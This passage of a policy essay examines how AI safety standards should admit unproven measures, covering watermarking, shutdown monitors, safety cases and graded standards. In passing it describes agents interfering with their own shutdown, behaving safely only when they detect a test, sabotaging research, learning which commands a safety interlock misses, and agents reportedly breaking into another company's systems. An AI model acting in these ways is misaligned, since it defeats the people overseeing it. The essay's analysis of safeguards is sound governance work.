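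The Lab marks some measures "(Experimental)". The literature often shows that these measures have an effect, but the researchers who proposed them typically warn that little is known about their drawbacks, or say that the work is still at the research stage. Gipiškis and colleagues take their idea of maturity from the Commission's request for AI standards, which describes the state of the art as consolidated knowledge accepted as good practice, not necessarily including the latest experimental research. They treat knowledge of the risks in the catalogue as state of the art, even where the measures against those risks are experimental.

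This is a sensible way to keep a serious risk in view when there is no proven answer to it. But the label is rough. Whether a measure gets it depends heavily on how cautious the original researchers were, so an overconfident team's measure could go unlabelled. The label also doesn't distinguish a measure that worked in one small trial from one that several laboratories have tested. A committee that copies an entry into a draft would need to keep the label and decide for itself whether the text should say "shall", "should" or neither.

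### Marking AI-generated content

The EU has already made one immature type of measure compulsory, though by law rather than through a standard. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect where it came from. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers can take account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

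The qualifier lets the duty apply before the techniques are good enough. A provider can't refuse to mark images because someone might remove the marks, but it also doesn't break the law merely because its marks fail against an attack that no technique could have survived. As techniques improve, the law requires more without a change to its text. But providers and authorities have to work out what is feasible at any given time.

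A code of practice now helps them do so. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the law's requirements. They therefore ask for two layers of marking on images, audio, video and text in formats that can carry metadata.

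The first layer is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file. Anyone can check the signature, but a screenshot does not preserve the record. The second layer is an imperceptible watermark in the content, which should be harder to remove. Plain text can't carry metadata, so under the code it needs only a watermark, and very short texts are exempt. Providers must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), even though the watermark may be less reliable than in very long texts.

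A simple text watermark is harder to detect reliably in short or edited text. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. In a 200-token text, ordinary writing would take about 100 tokens from the favoured half, while watermarked writing might take 120, or 60 per cent. Ordinary text would reach 120 by chance about 3 times in 1,000, so a school that used this threshold to check 10,000 essays written by people would wrongly flag about 30. In a text of only 50 tokens, ordinary writing would reach 60 per cent by chance about one time in ten. If someone reworded half of the 200 watermarked tokens, the expected count would fall to 110, which ordinary text would reach about 9 times in 100.

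The code lets providers restrict text detection to verified experts, to compensate for its lower reliability. This should reduce careless accusations, but most readers then can't check a text themselves.

Published tests of watermarks have had mixed results. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a text watermark on nearly 20 million chatbot responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings (*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024). They acknowledged that editing and paraphrasing weaken the mark. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to watermarked images and then used AI models to reconstruct them (*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, 2024). All four schemes they tested, which hide the mark in small changes to the pixels, were vulnerable to this attack. Watermarks can help identify content that nobody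 has tried to disguise, but they are much weaker against determined forgers, who pose the greatest threat to the public.

### Authority for weak measures

Critics of early admission can cite the marking rules as an example of what goes wrong. Viewers who learn to look for marks may trust an unmarked forgery more. The code may also favour today's techniques over better ones, because it names signed metadata and watermarks and requires a provider that prefers an alternative to prove that the alternative performs at least as well. But the code does leave room for new techniques, since Bontcheva and colleagues accept documented internal tests, subject to review by the authorities, until recognised benchmarks exist.

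But the easiest choice for a provider is to do what the code describes. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU, while authorities will assess other approaches individually. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, says only one existing technology, C2PA, meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name it. A rival would have to persuade customers to give up a format that many other companies use. O'Keefe and colleagues listed a preference for uniformity over experimentation among the drawbacks of standards.

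But without the duty, many providers would have had little reason to mark anything, and researchers less reason to build better marks. The code encourages providers to develop new techniques and benchmarks, and its signatories now need both. The duty has applied only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to say whether it has done more to improve marking or to keep the first techniques in place.

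The objection is more serious for a measure like Holtman's shutdown design. If a forger removes a watermark, the public is mostly back where it was before the law, apart from any misplaced trust. But a reward correction of the wrong size could make an agent interfere with its own shutdown while its operators trust it. This is a problem for supporters of early admission, whose best reason for acting early was to prevent severe harm. Provisional status or a review date would limit how long a bad clause lasts, but neither would help if the agent did irreversible damage first. For such agents, the committee has a stronger case for immediately requiring monitoring and failure reports than for requiring an untested change to the agent's goals.

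## The case for matching a measure's status to its evidence

A committee that finds a shutdown monitor promising but unproven can describe it in an informative annex, recommend it when other laboratories confirm the results, and require it once operators have used it successfully. On this view, both the strict camp and the early-admission camp are wrong to treat admission as a single decision to accept or reject a measure.

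A mistake in a standard usually does more harm the more binding the text is. If an annex describes a useless monitor, a few readers waste some time, but if a clause requires it, every developer who claims conformity has to pay to implement it.

Lower uptake alone doesn't justify requiring less evidence for a recommendation than for a requirement. Suppose a monitor costs each developer €1 million and, if it works, prevents €4 million of harm per developer. Requiring it pays off on average if the chance that it works is above 25 per cent. If the committee only recommends the monitor and half of the developers use it, the total benefit and the total cost both halve, so the break-even chance is still 25 per cent. The case for a lower bar therefore depends on how developers use their freedom to choose. They can skip the monitor where it suits their systems badly, and the committee can learn from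 those who use it before requiring it of everyone else.

Bengio and colleagues report that there is still limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world. Most measures would therefore start at or near the lowest status, and the rules for raising their status would matter a great deal.

### Two meanings of "state of the art"

Laws and standards often call for developers to follow the state of the art. ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardisation, defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on "relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". The Commission's request for the AI Act's standards uses the same definition, and Gipiškis and colleagues follow that request in their catalogue.

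The EU defines the state of the art differently for the most capable AI models. Developers of these models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology" (quoted in Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, 2026). Companies that sign the Code recognise that they will often need to use "at least the state of the art". They can use something less advanced if it conclusively rules out systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

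Suppose one university team has published a shutdown monitor that works well, and a second team has reproduced the result. Under Guide 2, the monitor probably isn't state of the art yet, because two studies are hardly consolidated findings. Under the Code, it may well be state of the art, and a developer who prefers an older monitor could then have to show conclusively that the older one is good enough. The forefront definition therefore requires less evidence for new measures and more for old ones.

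The Code leaves developers some room to use their own methods. Its signatories recognise that alternatives merit wider adoption if a developer can show that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions. But if those standards are based on consolidated findings, a developer could follow a new one faithfully and still be behind the forefront.

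The older definition is also flawed. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the Commission's wording as so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether standards must follow the existing state of technical capability or define it. Guide 2 makes this worse, because a note to its next definition lets readers presume that a standard reached by proper consultation and consensus reflects what most experts accept. A committee could admit a weak monitor, and a later committee could cite the resulting standard as evidence that the monitor is state of the art.

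German law avoids some of the confusion by using separate terms. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the "generally recognised rules of technology" are those most practitioners already accept. The "state of the art" is at the front of technical development, whether or not practitioners have adopted it. This meaning is closer to the Code's than to Guide 2's. Nuclear law uses a stricter standard, the "state of science and technology". Under it, the authority must refuse to license a plant if scientists consider a precaution necessary but nobody can yet build it.

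### Who decides what counts

Eder and colleagues wrote their memo for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They point out that neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to tell which measures are state of the art, how to settle competing claims or when to update expectations. Developers need answers because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods for central tasks such as testing models and modelling risks. The Commission was due to begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

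The memo's main claim is that the leading companies should not decide by themselves what counts as the state of the art. If it were whatever they all did, they could keep it low by all doing little. Eder and colleagues want scholars, civil society and independent experts to establish it through scientific debate. Anyone could advance it with robust evidence. The Future Society (2026), in a summary under the same title, gives as examples peer review, independent reproduction and the structured collection of expert judgements.

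A measure would have to meet three criteria, which Eder and colleagues base on precedents in EU law. The first is availability, meaning that developers can adopt the measure. Partial disclosure by its inventor could be enough where publishing the full details would help attackers or make the measure less effective.

Assessing proportionality means comparing what a measure achieves with the burden it imposes. The Future Society wants measures to be on the "optimal frontier" between safety and burden, which presumably means no alternative offers more safety for the same burden, or the same safety for less. Under the memo's approach, a high or uncertain risk justifies more demanding measures even if they impose a greater burden.

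Verifiability means that people other than the developer can examine the claim. They need clear documentation of the methods and, where the claim depends on tests, results they can reproduce. This is much more demanding than the ISO and IEC rule of the same name, which requires only that an inspector can check whether a developer has complied.

The process would start with a search for gaps in current measures, such as a new risk they address poorly. Companies, universities and others would then develop measures and send evidence for them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office would decide whether a measure met the criteria and announce the result.

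For disputed or important claims, the AI Office could ask the Scientific Panel for an opinion. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) describes the Panel as a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities on applying the AI Act. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, its members should be independent of every AI provider and publish declarations of interest. Eder and colleagues want the Panel to have a formal role in judging measures, which would give the AI Office a body to consult when a company and its critics disagree.

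The Future Society also proposes a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. It wants the AI Office to open secure channels for evidence, regularly consult existing expert networks, and issue guidance on how to evaluate effectiveness.

The AI Office would still make a yes-or-no decision, so the memo doesn't propose a full set of status levels. But a standards committee could use the same criteria to decide when to move a measure from a note to a recommendation, or from a recommendation to a requirement.

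### A shutdown monitor applies

Suppose a university team submits a monitor that reads an agent's actions and raises an alarm when the agent interferes with its own shutdown. The monitor catches 90 of 100 staged attempts. A second laboratory builds it from the published description, and its version catches 84, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The monitor adds 4 per cent to the cost of running the agent.

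The monitor meets the availability criterion because any developer can run it. The team might want to keep some warning signs secret so that nobody can train an agent to avoid them. The AI Office would then have to decide how much the team can withhold while still letting other developers build the monitor properly.

Verifiability is harder to establish. The results are reproducible, but both laboratories used small agents, while the Code covers the most capable models. Someone has to judge whether success with a small agent is good evidence about a much larger one, and reproducing the experiment a third time wouldn't help with that judgment.

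For proportionality, the AI Office would compare the monitor with its rivals:

| Monitor | Attempts caught out of 100 | Added running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple monitor | 60 | 1% |
| New monitor (second laboratory's result) | 84 | 4% |
| Older monitor | 80 | 6% |
| Two monitors combined | 93 | 15% |

The older monitor can be ruled out because the new one catches more attempts and costs less. None of the other three beats another on both counts, so all of them are on the frontier. The AI Office still has to decide whether catching nine more attempts in 100 is worth almost four times the cost. The precautionary principle favours the combined monitors if an uncaught attempt could be catastrophic, but it gives no way to determine how much extra cost is reasonable.

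Each of these judgements takes time and expertise. The European technology policy think tank interface expects the Code's success to depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it. A process in which officials must keep assessing new measures probably depends on the same things. Given these results, a standards committee might recommend the monitor for small agents and, for larger ones, describe it in a note.

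### Graded techniques in IEC 61508

Engineers in other industries have used graded recommendations for decades. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as an emergency shutdown system working correctly. Its users assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how reliable the function has to be. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and SIL 4 means fewer than one in 100 million hours.

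A hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate SIL 4 by running one copy of the software and waiting for it to fail. Part 3 of the standard instead has tables of techniques for each stage of software development, with a grade for each technique at each level. Three entries from the 2010 edition show how the grades change:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
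|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing of software modules | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal methods for specifying requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Black-box testing checks a program's outputs without looking at its code, and formal methods describe what a program must do in mathematical language. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should explain why and get the assessor to agree with the explanation. This makes "highly recommended" stronger than an ordinary "should" and weaker than "shall". A developer who uses a technique marked "not recommended" has to justify that choice in the same way.

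The entry on artificial intelligence covers only software that uses AI to correct faults while the system is running, and even there it allows a justified exception. People sometimes cite it as if it banned AI from safety systems. The committee wrote it long before today's machine learning.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report from January 2024, classifies AI partly by how directly it affects a safety function, from making the function's decisions to having no influence on it. It also classifies AI technology by whether engineers have suitable methods for it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for some technology. Other technology needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and for the most difficult technology they cannot yet identify a sufficient set.

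The report contains no requirements and did not change the table in IEC 61508. ISO and IEC experts have since worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements. For cars, ISO published a Publicly Available Specification on safety and AI, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. The subject has therefore moved up gradually, much as supporters of the ladder would like.

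The tables in IEC 61508 are less helpful on how much evidence each step should need. They grade formal methods more highly where a failure would matter more, although the evidence that these methods work is the same in every column. The grades come largely from expert judgement, and the tables don't show how much each technique reduces failures.

A committee should consider the stakes as well as the evidence. On the same test results, an AI safety standard could recommend a shutdown monitor for agents that book holidays and highly recommend it for agents that control a power grid. Higher stakes count against fault correction, because it changes what the system does and could itself cause an accident. Holtman's correction to an agent's rewards has the same problem, so higher stakes are a reason to demand more evidence for it, even though they may be a reason to recommend the monitor sooner.

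### Ofcom's points for evidence

A UK scheme grades the evidence directly. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorism or child sexual abuse content. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out draft minimum standards for such technology. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) followed on 4 September.

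In the draft, a developer answers questions under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. The points become a score out of 100. A tool needs 80 on the objective that covers its measured performance, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each principle. The draft also requires a weighted average of 60, but any tool with at least 60 on all four principles already meets that requirement.

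The large gap between 1 and 5 points makes the scheme strict about weak evidence. A tool with limited evidence on every question would score 20 out of 100 and fail. Ofcom gives five sample questions on measured performance, and on one of them a tool would get only 1 point if its studies lasted less than six months. If these were the only questions, a new tool could still pass with full marks on the other four, because it would have 21 points out of 25, or 84 per cent. With limited evidence on a second question, it would have 17 points, or 68 per cent, and fail.

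Despite its name, the draft sets no maximum error rate. Developers must measure how often their tool wrongly flags innocent material, and the results must show that the tool can detect illegal content and suits its intended setting. The assessor decides what is good enough. Ofcom had also consulted on a scheme with independent performance tests, and considered where testers could get illegal and harmless material and how to reduce the risk that developers had already trained their tools on it. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing in favour of an audit. Full marks on the main performance question still require independent verification.

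Ofcom must separately decide that using an accredited tool is necessary and proportionate before it orders a platform to use it. Accreditation alone doesn't mean that Ofcom endorses the tool or that anyone has to use it. A standards committee could copy this by keeping a list of measures with good evidence and deciding in each standard whether to require any of them.

The Act also provides for the possibility that no measure passes. For child sexual abuse content, Ofcom can order a platform to use its best endeavours to develop or find technology that meets the minimum standards. A committee with no proven shutdown monitor could similarly require developers to work on one and report their results.

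It is too early to know how well any of this works. Ofcom (2026) told Parliament that during 2025 it was still preparing to use its powers, and in May 2026 it had not yet set up the accreditation scheme.

### Moving measures down and out

A measure's status should be able to fall as well as rise. When a committee reviews an ISO or IEC standard, it can confirm, revise or withdraw it, but no one has to test the measures again. In the review ballot, national bodies mainly report whether their country uses the document and recommend what to do with it, so a popular but ineffective filter could easily stay in a standard.

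The timetable for provisional documents has also become looser. Under the ISO rules that the 2026 Directives replaced, committees reviewed a Technical Specification after three years, and ISO recommended that it last no more than six. Committees can now wait five years before the first review. Only Publicly Available Specifications still have a firm time limit.

The number of withdrawn standards is a poor guide to how often measures fail, because ISO withdraws the old edition of a standard whenever it publishes a new one. Individual cases are more informative. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977, although the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that year that its keys were too short. The government reaffirmed the standard three times before the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine in 1998 that found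 a DES key in 56 hours. The 1999 edition allowed ordinary DES only in older systems, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

Reducing the status of DES before withdrawing it gave users time to replace equipment. But DES was not withdrawn until seven years after a public demonstration that it could be broken, and a demonstration that an output filter fails will rarely be as clear.

### Provisional entries that stay

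Critics of the ladder worry that nobody will come back to promote or remove a measure once it is in a standard, and the history of the internet gives them good evidence. HTTP/1.1, the protocol web browsers used for years to fetch pages, became a Proposed Standard in 1997 but not a full Internet Standard until 2022, long after most of the world had come to depend on it. In 2014, the IETF acknowledged that most specifications never advance beyond the first level and that its reviewers had become stricter about admitting them. If committees expect provisional entries to stay, they will probably demand more evidence at the start, and the ladder will lose much of its purpose.

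Medicine has also been slow to withdraw a product that failed its later test. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company run another trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to require that such a trial be under way before approval.

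A standards committee could adopt a similar rule. It might recommend a shutdown monitor only once a laboratory has agreed to test it on larger agents, and have the recommendation lapse after three years unless the committee votes to renew it. The burden of winning a majority would then shift from a weak measure's critics to its supporters. But a good measure could also lapse because nobody paid for the testing.

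### When "should" becomes "shall"

Regulators, customers and courts can also treat a recommendation as a requirement. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and three years later the president ordered federal agencies to use it. A company that does not use a recommended monitor may have to explain why to an insurer or a judge after an accident, even if it had good reasons.

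EU law limits this somewhat, because a document containing only recommendations can't give a presumption of conformity. Committees can also copy Ofcom and state that an entry is not an endorsement. But a purchasing department that wants a simple checklist may well ignore the disclaimer.

A committee should therefore assume that some developers will in effect have to follow its recommendations. That may be acceptable for a shutdown monitor that only watches the agent, since the main risks are wasted money and misplaced trust. But an untested change to the agent's rewards could make the agent more dangerous, so the committee should keep such a change in an informative note until the committee would be willing to have every developer use it.

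## The case for standardising results and processes instead of techniques

A standard can set the result an agent must achieve and let the developer choose the method. It can also specify a process, as EN 18286 does for quality management. Neither approach names a new technique, so the committee doesn't have to rank shutdown monitors or decide whether an unproven technique works.

Supporters of this position disagree about who should supply the detail that the standard leaves out. Some would leave it to each developer, who would have to show that its own system achieves the required result. Others would limit formal standards bodies to settled matters and have industry consortia and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) write the detailed specifications.

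### Setting the result

Suppose a standard requires a chat system to give harmful answers to no more than 1 in 1,000 of the requests in Annex A. One developer might meet the limit with an output filter. Another might remove dangerous chemistry from the training data, so that its model has little harmful knowledge. If the standard required a filter instead, the second developer would have to add one that it may not need.

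In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, an essay in a Columbia law journal, the legal scholar Yoo (2026) argues that AI standards must contain substantive performance requirements. His reason is mainly commercial. Several companies usually build an AI product together, with one supplying data, another training the model, a third adapting it and a fourth selling the service. Each company needs a standard for checking the parts it gets from the others. Yoo expects different industries to need different standards, and he cites with approval the Australian Productivity Commission's advice to regulate outcomes where possible, because rules about particular technologies quickly go out of date.

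His main example is an IEEE standard on automated driving, which covers seven common road scenarios. It lists 23 attributes that people can verify by inspection and six that they can demonstrate only in real-world use. It identifies seven forms of validation, from formal methods and simulation to tests on public roads. But the standard deals with the assumptions in a developer's safety model, such as how other road users may behave, and sets no maximum crash rate, so it is closer to a process standard than to the kind of performance requirement in the chat example.

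Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Yoo points out that a model with 99.999 per cent accuracy still makes one error in every 100,000 answers, so a limit of zero is unrealistic. He wants to compare the system with what would happen without it, which for a self-driving car means a competent human driver. This works less well for an agent that resists its own shutdown, because without the agent that danger would not exist. The committee would have to weigh the danger against the agent's benefits without data comparable to crash statistics.

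A developer can also meet a numerical limit without achieving what the committee wanted. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model that detects a safety test could similarly behave more safely during the test, even if nobody programmed it to.

### How a safety case works

As with SIL 4 software, nobody can run a grid agent for long enough to measure directly how often it causes a severe accident. The developer can instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. British offshore oil operators had to adopt them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry wanted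 operators to show how they met safety goals, because following detailed rules had not been enough.

Suppose a standard allows a grid agent to cause no more than one blackout per 1,000 years of operation. A developer's safety case, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will cause no more than one blackout per 1,000 years |
| Argument | A blackout happens only if the agent sends a dangerous command and a separate safety device, the interlock, fails to block it. The agent sends at most 10 dangerous commands a year, and the interlock misses at most 1 in 10,000 |
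| Evidence about the agent | It sent 4 dangerous commands in a simulated year |
| Evidence about the interlock | It blocked all 30,000 dangerous commands in a test |

Ten dangerous commands a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, would cause an average of one blackout per 1,000 years. The evidence supports both numbers. If the simulation is realistic, 4 dangerous commands in a year make a true rate above 10 a year unlikely, and 30,000 tests without a miss make a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 unlikely.

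The argument is weak because it assumes that the interlock misses commands by chance. An agent that had learned which commands the interlock misses could send exactly those, and ten dangerous commands a year might then cause ten blackouts. More random tests wouldn't rule this out, so an assessor should ask what information the agent has about the interlock and whether anyone has tried to get past it.

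Safety cases have the advantage that the assessor can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. The developer can respond by changing the system, for example by requiring a human operator to approve every switching command. The standard doesn't need to mention interlocks or human approval.

The grid case relies on control, because the interlock is supposed to prevent harm even when the agent misbehaves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that frontier AI developers can also argue that a model is unable to cause the harm or is unlikely to attempt it. A developer could show inability fairly easily if the agent had no connection to the switches. It is much harder to show that a capable agent will not attempt the harm.

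A theoretical proposal can enter a safety case even if the standard never mentions it, and the assessor then has to decide how much weight to give it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on such a proposal. It concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate, in which a second AI system points out flaws in the first one's output, and would continue the training after deployment to keep the agent honest. The sketch sets out the assumptions behind this plan and the research still needed to make it work.

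Anthropic, which has published its own sketches of safety cases, expects that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally like a case to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that the method is at an early stage, that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with more dangerous abilities, and that regulators need more capacity to review developers' submissions.

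Even an experienced industry can write a bad safety case. A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the critical danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

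On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. During an evaluation that July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dangerous behaviour can therefore appear long before a product reaches the market, where standards usually apply.

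OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that the documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because unexpected behaviour at each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training against misbehaviour, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the review procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the training team's case for the run, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI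 activates a plan to pause the affected runs.

The dissenting report is a good idea, and might have helped the Nimrod team. But OpenAI's guidelines favour particular techniques more than the idea of a safety case suggests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, OpenAI recommends keeping records of what agents do in storage that nobody can overwrite, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A standard that required a safety case could leave out both techniques, but assessors would soon need a view on them.

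The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. A board committee can oversee the decisions. This is the company's own account, and outsiders would need to see the safety cases to judge how demanding the reviews are.

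### The frontier and the trailing edge

Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, want formal standards bodies to keep away from new techniques for a different reason, which is that they think these bodies are badly suited to assessing them. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, people in competing organisations such as industry consortia, and users of standards in government and companies. They wanted this variety because standards writers have a stake in their own institutions. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

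Roberts and Ziosi looked at one problem, harmful bias in large language models. Engineers have well-researched ways to reduce bias in a system with one task, such as accepting or rejecting job applications. They can compare the acceptance rates of different groups and then adjust the data, the training or the results. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so there may be no single rate to compare. Other companies also build products on it, so a bias in the model can spread to all those products. Most existing standards on bias assume a system with one task.

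The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, and they respected the formal bodies' procedures. They described four problems.

Few companies adopt AI standards, although some have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Companies have little commercial reason to follow a standard that mainly protects other people. Consortia and government institutes also publish so many similar documents that interviewees felt overwhelmed. Certification could encourage adoption, but a certificate for a language model may soon lose its value because developers keep changing the model.

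Fairness also involves moral and legal choices that engineers can't settle by measurement. Under the American four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. If an employer interviews 50 per cent of male applicants, for example, it should interview at least 40 per cent of female applicants. One interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the UK.

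The third problem was unequal participation. Charities, small companies and poorer countries often lack the time and money to take part properly, even though SC 42, the international committee on AI, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards for large technology companies with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some large companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. Other large companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

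Finally, the formal bodies are slow. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. The faster routes are still slow compared with AI development, and they bring less scrutiny. Wider participation can add to the delay, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions that a committee has nearly settled. An interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, so a person could spend an entire short project learning how to take part.

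Roberts and Ziosi consider letting newer organisations replace the formal bodies, as happened with internet standards. They reject this because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, while AI companies have less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. They also doubt that the formal bodies should simply work faster, since this could weaken the consensus procedures that earned them their reputation.

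They instead recommend dividing the work. Formal bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems that a committee can address with general procedures and management practices. Safety institutes and consortia would write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to evaluate its model for specified risks, and the developer might then use a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

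For the shutdown monitor, the formal standard would require the developer to test whether operators can stop the agent. A safety institute would publish the tests and replace them when agents learned to pass them without being safe. The institute could make the change in weeks, without an international ballot.

The interviews are good evidence that formal procedures are slow and that participation is unequal. They are weaker evidence for the division of labour, because they don't compare the quality of specifications from institutes or consortia with that of formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi also say that their case does not represent all of advanced AI. Agreement is probably harder to reach on fairness than on a grid agent, since most countries would want operators to be able to switch the agent off. But slow procedures could be a bigger problem for agents than for bias, because agents'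 abilities change so quickly.

They fear that companies could dominate the formal bodies' faster routes, but their own proposal raises the same concern, because a consortium of AI companies may give outsiders even less influence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to form a frontier AI standards body by early 2027 (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It would have the expertise to write detailed specifications quickly, but its founders would also have to follow them.

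Safety institutes are a better choice in this respect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they have technical expertise and a government mandate, and can bring national experts together. It considers three groups in which they could cooperate: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, those countries plus China, and a globally inclusive group. The inclusive group would answer some of the complaints about participation but might bring back the delays. Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with formal bodies still appeared weak.

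### From early work to a formal draft

NIST is trying to connect the two kinds of organisation through its "zero drafts". It collects ideas from a wide range of people, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a formal standards body as a starting point. The formal body can change the text, which still has to pass its usual approval procedure. This process lets people without a committee seat comment early.

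In 2025, as part of a project that began as a pilot, NIST published outlines for drafts on testing AI systems and on documenting datasets and models. Both subjects suit standards for results and processes, since a standard can specify how to test or document a model without choosing its safeguards. Roberts and Ziosi would like formal standards bodies to make more use of such drafts. Some civil society groups they interviewed doubted that commenting on a draft would give them real influence without full participation in the committee.

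NIST could also attach evidence to a zero draft, such as the results of trials showing whether different laboratories get the same answer from a proposed test. The committee could then examine this evidence before it argued about the wording, although the ISO and IEC procedure would not require it to.

In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a stopgap until formal standards arrive, which often takes up to three years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

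### Who judges the evidence?

Under all of these arrangements, someone still has to decide whether a safeguard works. If a committee requires only that "the developer shall show that the grid agent is acceptably safe", an assessor has to decide whether 30,000 tests of the interlock are enough. Where there is no outside assessor, the developer decides, and different developers may reach different answers to a question the committee could have settled for all of them.

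Some of this is desirable. Evidence about one agent on one grid can be more relevant than an average across many products, and a developer knows more about its own agent than a committee does, although it also wants to sell that agent.

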